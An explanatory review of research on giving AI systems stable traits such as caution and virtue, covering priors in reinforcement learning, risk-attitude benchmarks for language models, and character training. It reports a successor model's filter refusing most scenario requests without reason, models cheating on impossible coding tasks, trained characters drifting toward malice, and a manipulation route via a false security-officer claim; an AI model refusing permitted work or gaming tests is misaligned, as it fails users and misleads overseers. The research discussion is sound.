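|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each decision | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Penalty on the average | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

When the penalty applies to the average, the medic's score influences how often the system takes risks, and the reward determines when it takes them. This would suit medic A from the earlier example, who is bold when a helicopter is coming and cautious when it isn't, but it would be wrong for medic B, who has the same overall score and the opposite pattern.

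### Virtues as priors

In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) suggested using affinity-based learning to train virtuous agents in role-playing games full of moral dilemmas. One experiment used a game based on *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer with a family to feed. The officer earns a salary for processing travellers correctly and is sometimes offered a bribe. The prior in this experiment favoured honest actions.

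*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) reviews results in which the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased, and its behaviour approached the prior for large λ. This held for different probabilities of arrest.

The two-option formula predicts the same pattern. If taking a bribe is worth 0.4 more than refusing it and the prior probability of refusing is 0.9, the agent refuses half the time when λ is 0.5 and 80 percent of the time when λ is 2. But if taking the bribe is worth 1.6 more, the agent refuses only half the time even when λ is 2. The probability of refusing falls steadily as the bribe grows, whereas most people would expect an honest officer to refuse large bribes as well as small ones.

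Ghasemi and Crowley call the experiment a major step but point out that the game was very simple, with one agent whose behaviour could not change the arrest probabilities. The results were also sensitive to the choice of λ and the prior.

Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, used a harder game, based on a board game about a couple. Two agents respond to each of 100 random scenes by choosing one of three options. Each agent has private goals, such as reaching a certain level of gentleness or discipline, and both need to keep the relationship satisfying, which usually means choosing the same option. Without a prior, the agents achieved 39 percent of their goals.

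Vishwanath and Omlin then added priors that depended on the situation. If an agent was still short of its target for gentleness, for example, the prior gave a probability of 0.6 to an option that would make it gentler and 0.2 to each of the other two. Agents that each had priors for a single trait achieved between 58 and 63 percent of all their goals. But a prior that gave all three options equal probability, and so contained no trait, already raised the figure to 57 percent. Most of the overall improvement may therefore have nothing to do with character.

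The effect on the chosen trait is much more convincing. Agents without a prior reached their targets for discipline and gentleness about half the time, while agents with a prior for one of these traits reached its target 98 or 99 percent of the time. When one agent had priors for all six traits and its partner had none, it reached its targets 98 percent of the time as the first player but 86 percent as the second. Vishwanath and Omlin attribute the lower figure to options that help one trait and harm another, but that doesn't explain why only the second player did worse.

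The right strength for the prior was difficult to find. A λ of 5 was enough for the private traits, but cooperation required a λ of 1,000. At that strength, the agents met their satisfaction goal 95 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent without a prior, but their average reward fell from about 30 to −8. An engineer who used one λ for a whole trait profile could easily make some traits overwhelming and others ineffective.

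Situation-dependent priors also need someone to write the rule that links situations to actions. Vishwanath and Omlin could write this rule because every option in their game was labeled with its numerical effect on each trait. A medic's choices have no such labels, so the engineer would have to infer the rule from the medic's decisions.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose changing λ during training and applying the penalty only to certain actions. They also want virtue priors that developers can update as norms change, but they call constructing and revising such priors an open problem.

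### A prior that yields to evidence

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a belief held before seeing the evidence and revised in light of it. In affinity-based learning, the prior stays where the developer set it, however many decisions the agent makes. Reward draws the agent away from the prior, but it isn't evidence about the expert, so high reward from risky treatments is no reason to think that the medic was bolder than her test suggested.

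A Bayesian engineer would treat the medic's level of caution as unknown and estimate it. Before testing her, the best guess is the average for medics, with an uncertainty equal to the spread among them. Call that spread one standard deviation of true caution, and measure everything in that unit. If a test has reliability R, the variance of its random error is (1 − R)/R. For bell-shaped scores, the rules of probability then give

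best estimate = R × score

uncertainty = √(1 − R)

Suppose the medic scores 2, or two of these units above average. The reliabilities below are averages for behavioural tasks and self-ratings, taken from the comparison of hundreds of risk-taking measures. In the last two rows, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of several tasks.

| Evidence for a score of 2 | Reliability | Best estimate | Uncertainty |
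|---|---|---|---|
| One behavioural task | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| One self-rating | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| Average of 10 tasks | 0.77 | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| Average of 100 tasks | 0.97 | 1.94 | 0.17 |

One task reduces the engineer's uncertainty only from 1 to 0.87, so the best estimate is much closer to the average medic than to the score. With more evidence, the estimate moves away from the starting assumption and towards what the medic did.

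These figures assume that the tasks' errors are unrelated and that all the tasks measure the same thing. They also apply only to what the tasks measure, not to the attitude that the medic would describe in a questionnaire. By the rough estimate given earlier, the two would correlate at only 0.26 even if both were measured without error. So even after 100 tasks, the engineer's best estimate of the attitude described in the questionnaire is about 0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.97.

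The Bayesian estimate can supply the default for a fixed penalty. Suppose the average medic takes the risky treatment half the time, and each unit of caution lowers that by 10 percentage points. An engineer who took the caution score of 2 at face value would set the prior at 0.3. The better estimate is 0.45 if the score came from one task and about 0.38 if it came from one self-rating. With λ at 2 and the same reward as before, the system would take the risk 40 percent of the time with the uncorrected prior, 55 percent with the task estimate and 48 percent with the self-rating estimate.

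The uncertainty itself has no effect on a system with a squared penalty. Let P be the medic's true rate of risk-taking, which the engineer doesn't know. Averaged over all the values that P might have, the penalty is

λ(p − mean of P)² + λ × variance of P

The second part is the same whatever the system does, so it cannot influence the system's choices. Two medics with the same best estimate therefore get identical systems, even if one did a single task and the other did a hundred.

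Lowering λ to allow for a poor measurement moves the system towards whatever earns the most reward, which isn't necessarily closer to the medic. This is reasonable only if the engineer has more confidence in the reward than in the measurement. Otherwise, it is better to keep λ where it is and use the uncertainty to decide whether to test the medic again.

### What should the evidence be about?

Some traits may be beliefs about the world. *Character alignment* (p.b., 2022), a short informal post, suggests that neuroticism is a prior that the world is dangerous, and conscientiousness a bet that care and attention to detail will pay off. An agent in an unfamiliar environment relies on what it learned elsewhere until it finds out how dangerous the new environment is. The post relies on introspection and offers no experiments, but the suggestion matters for how a copied trait should respond to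 new facts.

For example, a regularizing prior built from the two surgeons' identical records would give both systems the same default, even after a trial shows that the operation works more often than surgeon B believed. The system modeled on surgeon B needs a belief about the operation that evidence can change, while the system modeled on surgeon A, who simply dislikes risk, needs a utility curve that the same evidence doesn't change.

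An informal proposal on an online forum goes further by treating the ideal level of a virtue, such as honesty, as unknown and using context to revise the estimate. Training supplies the prior, perhaps 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A doctor who has to tell a patient about a terminal illness may need more tact, so the estimate drops. The proposal also scores actions with a bell curve around the revised level, so too much honesty scores as badly as too little.

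A system like this would be easy to manipulate, because whoever describes the context can change the system's character. Someone might claim to be a security officer who needs a convincing phishing email for an official test. The proposal therefore weights context by trust in its source:

new level = (habitual level + w × level suggested by context)/(1 + w)

w = trust × variance of the prior/variance of the context signal

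Suppose the habitual level is 0.9, the context suggests 0.5 and the two variances are equal. With full trust (1), the new level is 0.7. If trust is only 0.1, as it might be for an unverified message, the level falls only to 0.86.

The author admits that the proposal has large gaps. Nobody has tested it, even in a simulation. Cultures disagree about virtues, and someone has to choose and define the traits. Most actions involve several traits at once, and the formulas do not cover such cases. The author is not a mathematician, relied heavily on an AI model for the formulas, and expects any failure to be in them.

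One weakness is that Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence for each possible value of the unknown quantity. That makes sense for a medic's test score, because her caution affects her answers. But the ideal level of honesty does not cause a patient's illness, so there is no such probability to measure. Someone has to decide how much tact an illness calls for, and that moral judgment then enters the formula as if it were data.

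The trust weight also needs a source, and a real doctor typing an unverified message would get the same low trust as an impostor. Poor measurement would make manipulation even easier. If the engineer is less sure of the habitual level and triples the prior's standard deviation, the prior's variance rises ninefold, and so does w. The same message with a trust of 0.1 would then lower honesty from 0.9 to 0.71 instead of 0.86.

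## Do language models have stable attitudes to risk?

To make a language model as cautious as a particular expert, an engineer has to change whatever attitude to risk the model already has. This is hard if that attitude shifts whenever someone rewords a question. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, distinguishes two properties. A model is stable if it makes the same choice when the question changes in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. It is consistent if it keeps the same attitude when something important changes, such as the stakes, the subject or who receives the payoff.

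Instability is a fault in almost any use, but inconsistency may not be, because different decisions can call for different attitudes to risk. Inconsistency does limit what a test can predict, since a model that takes risks with $1,000 in a trial may be overly cautious with a pension fund.

### The same gamble in different words

The basic test used the same gamble as the earlier example, an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Models chose between the gamble and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, 50 times for each amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which a model picks each option half the time. The amounts rise in whole tokens, so a model that always prefers the gamble to 9 tokens and always prefers a sure 10 to the gamble scores 9.5. In practice, then, a score of 9.5 counts as indifference to risk.

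Mikaelson and colleagues first tested five generations of OpenAI models. The full-size models' certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Under the utility function used earlier, r fell from about 0.29 to almost zero. Smaller models changed more erratically. The mini version scored 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation and 10.02 in the next, but by GPT-5.6 every size was within half a token of risk neutrality. Stability also improved in most generations, and larger models were more stable.

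The researchers then gave four newer models dozens of versions of the question. Some versions were in another style, such as legal language or a drill sergeant's orders. Others added a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday." The table shows how much each model's certainty equivalent varied, in tokens.

| What changed | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
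| Nothing (standard deviation) | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Style of the question | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| An added sentence | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sure amounts shown together or separately | 1.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Format of the answer | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

The figures for style and added sentences leave out the most variable fifth of the versions. Higher figures mean more variation, so Opus 5 was by far the least stable model, although one sentence in the paper describes it as substantially more stable than the others. The zeros slightly overstate stability because the test can miss small shifts. If a model's true switching point moved from 9.2 to 9.8 tokens, its answer would still change between 9 and 10.

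### Caution grows with the stakes

A model that handles risk consistently with 20 tokens may not do so with larger sums. Another test used gambles with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying half its average or one and a half times its average. The table shows roughly how much of the average payoff each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

| Model | Average payoff of $10 | Average payoff of $10 million |
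|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

At the highest stakes, Sonnet 5 would trade an even chance of $5 million or $15 million for about $7.6 million. Difficulty with arithmetic can't explain this, because the question stated the average payoff. No single value of r can explain it either, because with that utility function a fixed r means giving up the same share of the average payoff at any stakes, and Sonnet's choices imply an r of about 0.75 at $10 and 1.9 at $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models may be imitating people, who also become more cautious as real stakes rise, or that safety training may have made the models more careful when more is at stake.

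Two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality at every level. But in a separate test with plain dollar gambles, Llama became much more cautious as the average payoff rose from $4 to $200. For a double-or-nothing gamble, the share of the average payoff it would give up to avoid the risk rose from 15 to 38 percent. The first test stated the average payoff, which may have encouraged Llama to base its choices on that figure. If so, how models' risk attitudes are measured affects the results, as it does with people.

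The smallest gamble in the stakes test, which paid $5 or $15, allows a fairly direct comparison with people. Students in Holzmeister and Stefan's study valued the same gamble in euros at about €8.90, which is 11 percent below its average payoff, and Sonnet 5 valued it 10 percent below. However, the students could win real money, and the comparison covers only the level of caution. The models' stability figures can't be compared with human reliability in this way, because human reliability depends on differences between people and the table above shows variation within one model.

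### Deciding for a person or another AI

Mikaelson and colleagues also told nine models that the tokens would go to the model itself, a human or another AI. Five models distinguished between these recipients. The table gives the certainty equivalents of those five and of GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
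| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

All five models were most cautious when choosing for a human. This may reflect a reasonable belief about people rather than a change in the models' own attitude to risk, because the instructions asked them to estimate what the recipient would want, and most people dislike risk. For Opus 5, changing the recipient from itself to a human shifted the figure by 1.12 tokens, only slightly more than the 0.95 tokens from swapping the order of the options.

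Giving the tokens a purpose usually made models more cautious. When the tokens stood for extra computer processors, Opus 5's certainty equivalent for itself fell by 0.51. When they determined how strongly someone would steer its future answers toward helpfulness, it fell by 1.06. GPT-5.6 Sol did not change.

### Realistic decisions

The differences were widest in 13 short scenarios about subjects such as crops, medical treatments, a pension fund and an AI system's own resources. Opus 5 was strongly averse to risk in six of them, meaning it gave up more than 20 percent of the average payoff. Most other models were close to risk-neutral in almost every scenario, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious about the pension fund.

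Opus 5's largest departure came in a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review. One framework guaranteed it 14 of every 100 decisions. The other gave it an even chance of 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus chose the guaranteed 14 and wrote that it should not maximise its independence, because oversight catches its errors. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, which were offered a guaranteed 34 instead of 14, calculated the gamble's average of 45 and took the gamble.

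This apparent extreme caution may have little to do with risk. Anyone who thinks 80 unsupervised decisions would be worse than 14 has good reason to refuse the gamble, whatever their attitude to risk. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate models' attitudes to risk from how much the models value each outcome. Some of Opus 5's apparent inconsistency therefore probably reflects a different view of which outcomes are worth having.

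The model was more cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios than it was with plain gambles of the same size and spread, and it was bolder in none of them. Neither it nor any other model clearly switched between avoiding risk in some situations and seeking it in others.

Opus 5.5, its successor, often gave no answer because a safety filter refused 70 percent of the requests in scenarios about AI and 33 percent in those about human affairs, without giving a reason. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. The researchers left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because of the refusals, which they describe as more extreme risk aversion. But when a request is refused, the model chooses neither the gamble nor the sure amount. The pattern also suggests that the refusals reflect the wording of the requests rather than caution. In the scenario about unsupervised decisions, the refusal rate was 89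 percent when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did.

### One rule for every gamble

Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models are more stable because they increasingly calculate each option's average payoff and choose the higher one. This calculation gives the same result whatever the question's wording. As evidence, they note that OpenAI's models became more stable and more risk-neutral over the same generations. The older models were also closer to risk-neutral when the format made calculation easier, for example when they saw all the sure amounts together or explained their reasoning before answering.

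The researchers then compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families in 21 situations (the 13 scenarios and eight versions of the token game). The situation clearly changed the older models' attitudes to risk in 65 of 131 usable cases, and the newer models' in 43 of 141. GPT-4o's attitude shifted in ten situations, but GPT-5.6's shifted in only one, the pension fund.

The models' written explanations suggest why. Other language models classified the reasons given for 13,538 choices of the option with the lower average, along with a sample of choices of the higher one. Most older models had calculated the average correctly but then gave more weight to something in the story. Newer models more often ignored the story. Among GPT's choices of the higher average, the share of explanations that ignored it rose from 35 percent in the older model to 93 percent in the newer one.

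This is decent evidence about gambles with stated odds. It would be stronger if the explanations were known to describe what produced the choices, but the researchers say this is unclear. The stakes test also limits the claim, because GPT-5.6 Sol departed from the average at high stakes even though the question stated the average.

Cautious models gave stable answers in some scenarios but not in others, which suggests that calculating averages is not the only source of stability. The researchers compared two kinds of scenario, with only three cases of each. When a bad outcome just meant less of something, such as revenue, changes in wording moved cautious models' answers by 15 to 24 percent of the distance between the gamble's best and worst payoffs. When a bad outcome had a drastic stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, models were equally cautious,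 but their answers moved by only 1 to 6 percent. The researchers tentatively conclude that stability comes from having one clear rule to follow, whether or not the rule is to maximise the average.

### Does a rule count as a trait?

A rule about average payoffs applies to far more decisions than the surgeon's rule about blood counts. For gambles with stated odds, the payoff rule makes a model at least as predictable as a trait would.

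The rule gives less guidance when someone has to decide what to average. The pension fund in the scenario would grow by either 12 or 2 percent a year for ten years, with equal probability. The average growth rate is 7 percent, but the average of the two possible final values corresponds to steady growth of 8 percent a year, and GPT-5.6 sometimes calculated it that way. A model offered a guaranteed 7.5 percent would take it under the first calculation and gamble under the second. Many decisions, including most in triage, come with no stated odds or payoffs, so a model has to supply its own before it can apply the rule.

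A trait also has to vary between decision-makers. If every model scores 9.5, the test has no differences to measure and its reliability is meaningless. The models may still differ when they have to judge the odds themselves, but a lottery with stated odds would not show this.

### Tasks without stated odds

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three such tasks. The models flew a simulated drone through hidden crosswinds, decided how urgently simulated patients needed care, and divided money among three assets with different volatility. In each task, a model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers placed its decision on a five-step scale from cautious to aggressive.

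They then fitted a curve showing how aggressively a model acts at each level of danger it perceives, and used the curve's average height to measure its attitude to risk. This addresses the problem of the two surgeons with identical records, because a model does not count as bold merely for seeing less danger.

Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task but the most cautious in triage and investment. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.62 with Grok and 1 without it. The higher figure overstates the agreement because Grok was excluded after the results were known. But if the rankings were random, five of the six models, whichever five they were, would share the same order in all three tasks less than once in 2,400 attempts.

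Only the models' ranking by caution carried over from one task to another. The level of danger at which a model switched to a safer decision varied between tasks, and so did the models' ranking by how sharply they responded to rising danger. An engineer who knew that a model was among the more cautious with investments could therefore guess that it would also be among the more cautious in triage, but not what it would decide for a given patient.

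Two of the tasks also measure more than attitude to risk. In the drone task, models rated the danger after the flight, so a model that flew boldly might report more danger because it had hit several walls. The triage task penalised missed emergencies more heavily than false alarms, so even a model indifferent to risk had a reason to be careful.

Sun and colleagues gave the same tasks to 100 people and found that human attitudes varied much more widely than the models' did. They take this to mean that training has pushed models toward a narrow band of behaviour. Sample size may explain part of the difference, because if attitudes follow a bell curve, six people chosen at random would on average cover only about half the range of 100. The comparison also measures only how much people differ from one another, not how consistent each person is.

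### Answers in a single letter

Models in these studies could usually reason before they answered. To find out what attitude to risk a model has before it reasons, Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, answering with only a letter. The question stated each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. They read the internal scores for "A" and "B" directly in models with public weights, and asked the other models repeatedly and counted their answers.

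They summarised each model's choices with a formula:

value = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the model's aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen3-8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 percent, and another an expected return of 6 percent and a standard deviation of 10 percent. With Qwen's β, the first has a value of 6.9 and the second 5.6, so Qwen favours the riskier portfolio. With Ministral's β, the values are −1.4 and 4.4, so Ministral favours the safer one.

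The choices were coherent in several ways. All the models favoured a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both counts, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and then C to A. But when two identical portfolios were labelled with different letters, most models strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two to the other. Among the models with public weights, position alone decided 14 percent of choices that traded return against risk, and 42 percent when the portfolios were about equally good.

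Buchanan and Foster corrected for position before estimating β, but the estimates still depended on wording. The table gives β in thousandths for three versions of the same question.

| Model | Original question | Compact list | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
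| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B was among the most cautious models with the original question and almost indifferent to risk with the compact list. The rank correlation is 0.14 between the first two columns, 0.57 between the first and third, and about zero between the second and third. With seven models, these correlations are very imprecise, but they give little reason to call the order of the models stable. Some models, such as Gemma 4, changed much less than others.

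### Why the findings differ

Buchanan and Foster found that every model they tested was risk-averse, while Mikaelson and colleagues found that many newer models barely respond to risk. The age of the models explains part of the difference. Buchanan and Foster's portfolio study included older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and older models were generally more cautious and less stable in Mikaelson and colleagues' study too.

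Lack of time to calculate is a less convincing explanation. The portfolio question stated the expected return, so a model indifferent to risk only had to pick the larger number. When four of the models reasoned before answering, β fell in two and rose in two. The subject may matter more, since the models' training data probably contains a lot of advice against gambling with savings. The portfolio study was entirely about investing, and a pension fund was the one scenario that made even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini strongly cautious.

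The studies also use "consistent" in different senses. Sun and colleagues require only that a model keep its rank among other models, while Mikaelson and colleagues require that it keep the same level of caution. Buchanan and Foster mainly tested whether a model's choices fit together. Choices can fit together within one set of questions even if the model's attitude to risk changes in the next.

### Predictability and sensitivity to context

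Mikaelson and colleagues see a trade-off between responding to context and being predictable. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices in plain gambles predicted its choices in almost every scenario, but only because it treated the scenarios as plain gambles. It did not distinguish between its own tokens and a person's. Opus 5 took account of duties and human oversight, and testing it only with tokens would have led to badly wrong predictions in several scenarios.

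The trade-off is not absolute, because behaviour that changes between situations can still follow a repeatable pattern, as Mischel and Shoda found with children at a summer camp. For example, the bridge and bank scenarios produced caution that hardly changed with the wording. A developer could predict a model with such a pattern after testing it in enough kinds of situation. Opus 5 is harder to predict because it also responds to irrelevant details, such as the order of the options.

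Predictability can also make a model worse at imitating people. As the sure amount rises, people usually shift gradually from mostly gambling to mostly taking the sure amount. Most of the newer models switched abruptly, although Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro shifted gradually in several situations. A system that always switches at the same amount may match an expert's average caution but not the variation in the expert's choices, and Cohn and colleagues found they needed to record that variation.

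None of these measurements shows how a model would act when the consequences are real. Mikaelson and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that the preferences models state do not correlate strongly with what they do as agents. One is a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, and the other is *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which compares models' stated preferences with those their choices reveal. Answers about hypothetical lotteries may be no better a guide to behavior. A model that is risk-neutral when 20 tokens are at stake might still be reckless with someone's files. Mikaelson and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether models' risk profiles predict cheating on tasks or breaking safety rules.

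## Does a trait trained into a model show in what it does?

A model trained to be cautious can learn to describe itself as cautious without learning to act cautiously. The easiest way to check the training is to give the model a questionnaire about how cautious it is, which takes seconds. Psychologists have used such questionnaires on people for a century, but a model's answers are useful only if they predict its behaviour.

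### Asking the model

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the self-reported traits of 12 language models with their behavior. Each model filled in questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on self-regulation (the ability to control oneself and pursue goals), then did tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, it decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion, to test whether it would give in. Other tasks measured implicit bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

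Only about 24 percent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. About one link in eight was therefore both significant and in the expected direction. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, with 82 percent of its links in the expected direction. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their agreeableness scores but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to users.

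The test was hard to pass because Han and colleagues looked for links between self-ratings and behaviour across repeated runs of the same model, which differed only in the random seed, the amount of randomness in the output and a few words of the instructions. If a model rated itself equally cautious every time and always turned over the same number of cards, there would be no correlation, even if its self-rating was accurate. Broad traits also predict single behaviours poorly in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20.

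Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game, whereas a Big Five item might ask whether it sees itself as cautious. The new items were based on a psychological theory of how intentions lead to actions. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

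When 11 models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, the narrow questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people. The correlation was 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for giving in to users and 0.22 for risk-taking, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 for the best Big Five traits on the same tasks. For implicit bias, the correlation was −0.59, so models that stated a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes tended to produce more of them. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for the theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But a developer who relied on a model's stated intention would expect less stereotyping when more was likely.

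A match between a model's words and its behaviour can be explained in two ways. Something lasting in the model may shape both, as a medic's caution might shape both her questionnaire answers and her triage. Alternatively, the earlier answer may influence the later act because it is still in the conversation. A language model writes each reply based on all the text before it, so a model that has just written that it intends to be careful may go on to act carefully. Models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it, although nobody had told them to.

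Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations distinguishes these explanations, because answers the model can no longer see cannot influence its behaviour. In most models, the link between answers and behaviour then largely disappeared. It held up best for implicit bias, where behaviour was almost identical from one conversation to the next, and partly for honesty. It disappeared for giving in to users, which depends heavily on what the user has just written. Giving each model a detailed persona made its self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not make its behaviour match them.

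A developer usually questions a model in one conversation and deploys it in thousands of others, so the separate test is the relevant one. Even under the easier conditions, risk-taking had the weakest of the three positive links. A developer therefore has to observe a model's decisions to find out whether training has made it cautious.

### How character training works

Unlike steering, character training changes the model itself, so the model has the trait even when it isn't steered or prompted. According to Lambert's 2026 lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, AI companies have published little about how they do it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic has described one early version, in which a model wrote questions relevant to a trait, answered them, and ranked its own answers by how well they showed the trait.

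Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version. It has three steps:

1. The developer writes a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. For a humorous character, one of them reads "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A stronger model, the teacher, reads the constitution and answers a large set of prompts in character. The model in training, the student, answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Training then makes the student more likely to write answers like the teacher's and less likely to write answers like its own earlier ones.
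3. The student writes about itself. It produces 10,000 replies to requests such as one for a long biography of itself, along with 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Further training on these texts fills in details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

The researchers gave each of three small models 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one. To avoid relying on self-reports, they told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen. Another model then judged from the reply which trait it was. They repeated this 25,000 times with pairs from a list of about 150 traits, which let them rank the traits by how strongly the model favoured them.

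Training raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The same constitution thus gave different models similar characters, which is an advantage over trait directions. Trained characters also held up better than prompted or steered ones when users told the models to break character.

However, these tests mostly measure style. When someone asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual and poetic models all refused, each in its own voice. Maiya and colleagues describe the training as changing manner more than content. An engineer who wants a system to copy a medic's decisions needs training to change which patient the system treats first, and would care little about its tone.

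### Training one trait shifts others

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous conference submission, took the 11 characters that Maiya's team had trained into one small Qwen model and scored each on all 11 constitutions. Language models judged pairs of responses to moral dilemmas, and the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. Models gained an average of 156 points on the trait they had been trained on. A gain of that size means that a model's underlying score was about 2.5 times (10^(156/400)) that of the untrained model.

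Most characters therefore acquired the trait they were meant to have, but other traits changed too. The sarcastic model's misalignment score rose by 140 points, more than the 115-point rise for the model trained to be malicious. Every character, even the loving one, scored lower on goodness than the original model, except the one trained for goodness. Training for goodness added only 15 points, probably because the model's developers had already trained it to be helpful and harmless.

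Prompting the model to be sarcastic did not make it seem malicious. Judges read the prompted sarcasm as a performance, while the trained version contained quieter hints of harm. A quick trial with a prompt may therefore miss side effects that appear only after training. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the trained characters took turns as judges, so some of the judgments about malice came from a malicious model. Still, an engineer who trained a model to copy a medic's dark humour along with her caution would have reason to check what else had changed.

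### From health advice to computer code

The largest test of whether trained conduct carries over comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and what they call downside-aware planning. A language model wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. In one, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, which means updating the robots' software while most of them are working. Each conversation had its own marking criteria, and this one's rewarded a small, reversible trial and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

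These conversations made up 5 percent of the training data for reinforcement learning. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The model trained on the traits data also did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health that the data had not been built around. Across all 53 tests, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

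The researchers then restricted the training conversations to health. The resulting model still improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. On impossible coding tasks, which test whether a model cheats, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. A model trained without any conversations about health or science also improved on health tests.

The improvement came from rewarding the traits, which improved results on seven of ten representative tests. When the team used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, results didn't improve significantly on any of the ten.

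It was also harder to make the trained model behave badly. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser cut the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but cut the trained model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. The team later trained models to give bad medical advice. This lowered scores on a general misalignment test by 0.36 in a model that had had no reinforcement learning, compared with 0.08 in the model with trained traits. On one health test, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, 0.35 and 0.31. The comparison model in this experiment had missed all the reinforcement learning, not just the 5 percent about traits, so the experiment can't show that the trait training made the difference.

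The trained model also refused to answer more often. Its refusal rate rose from 13 to 24 percent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. This doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that neither model refused.

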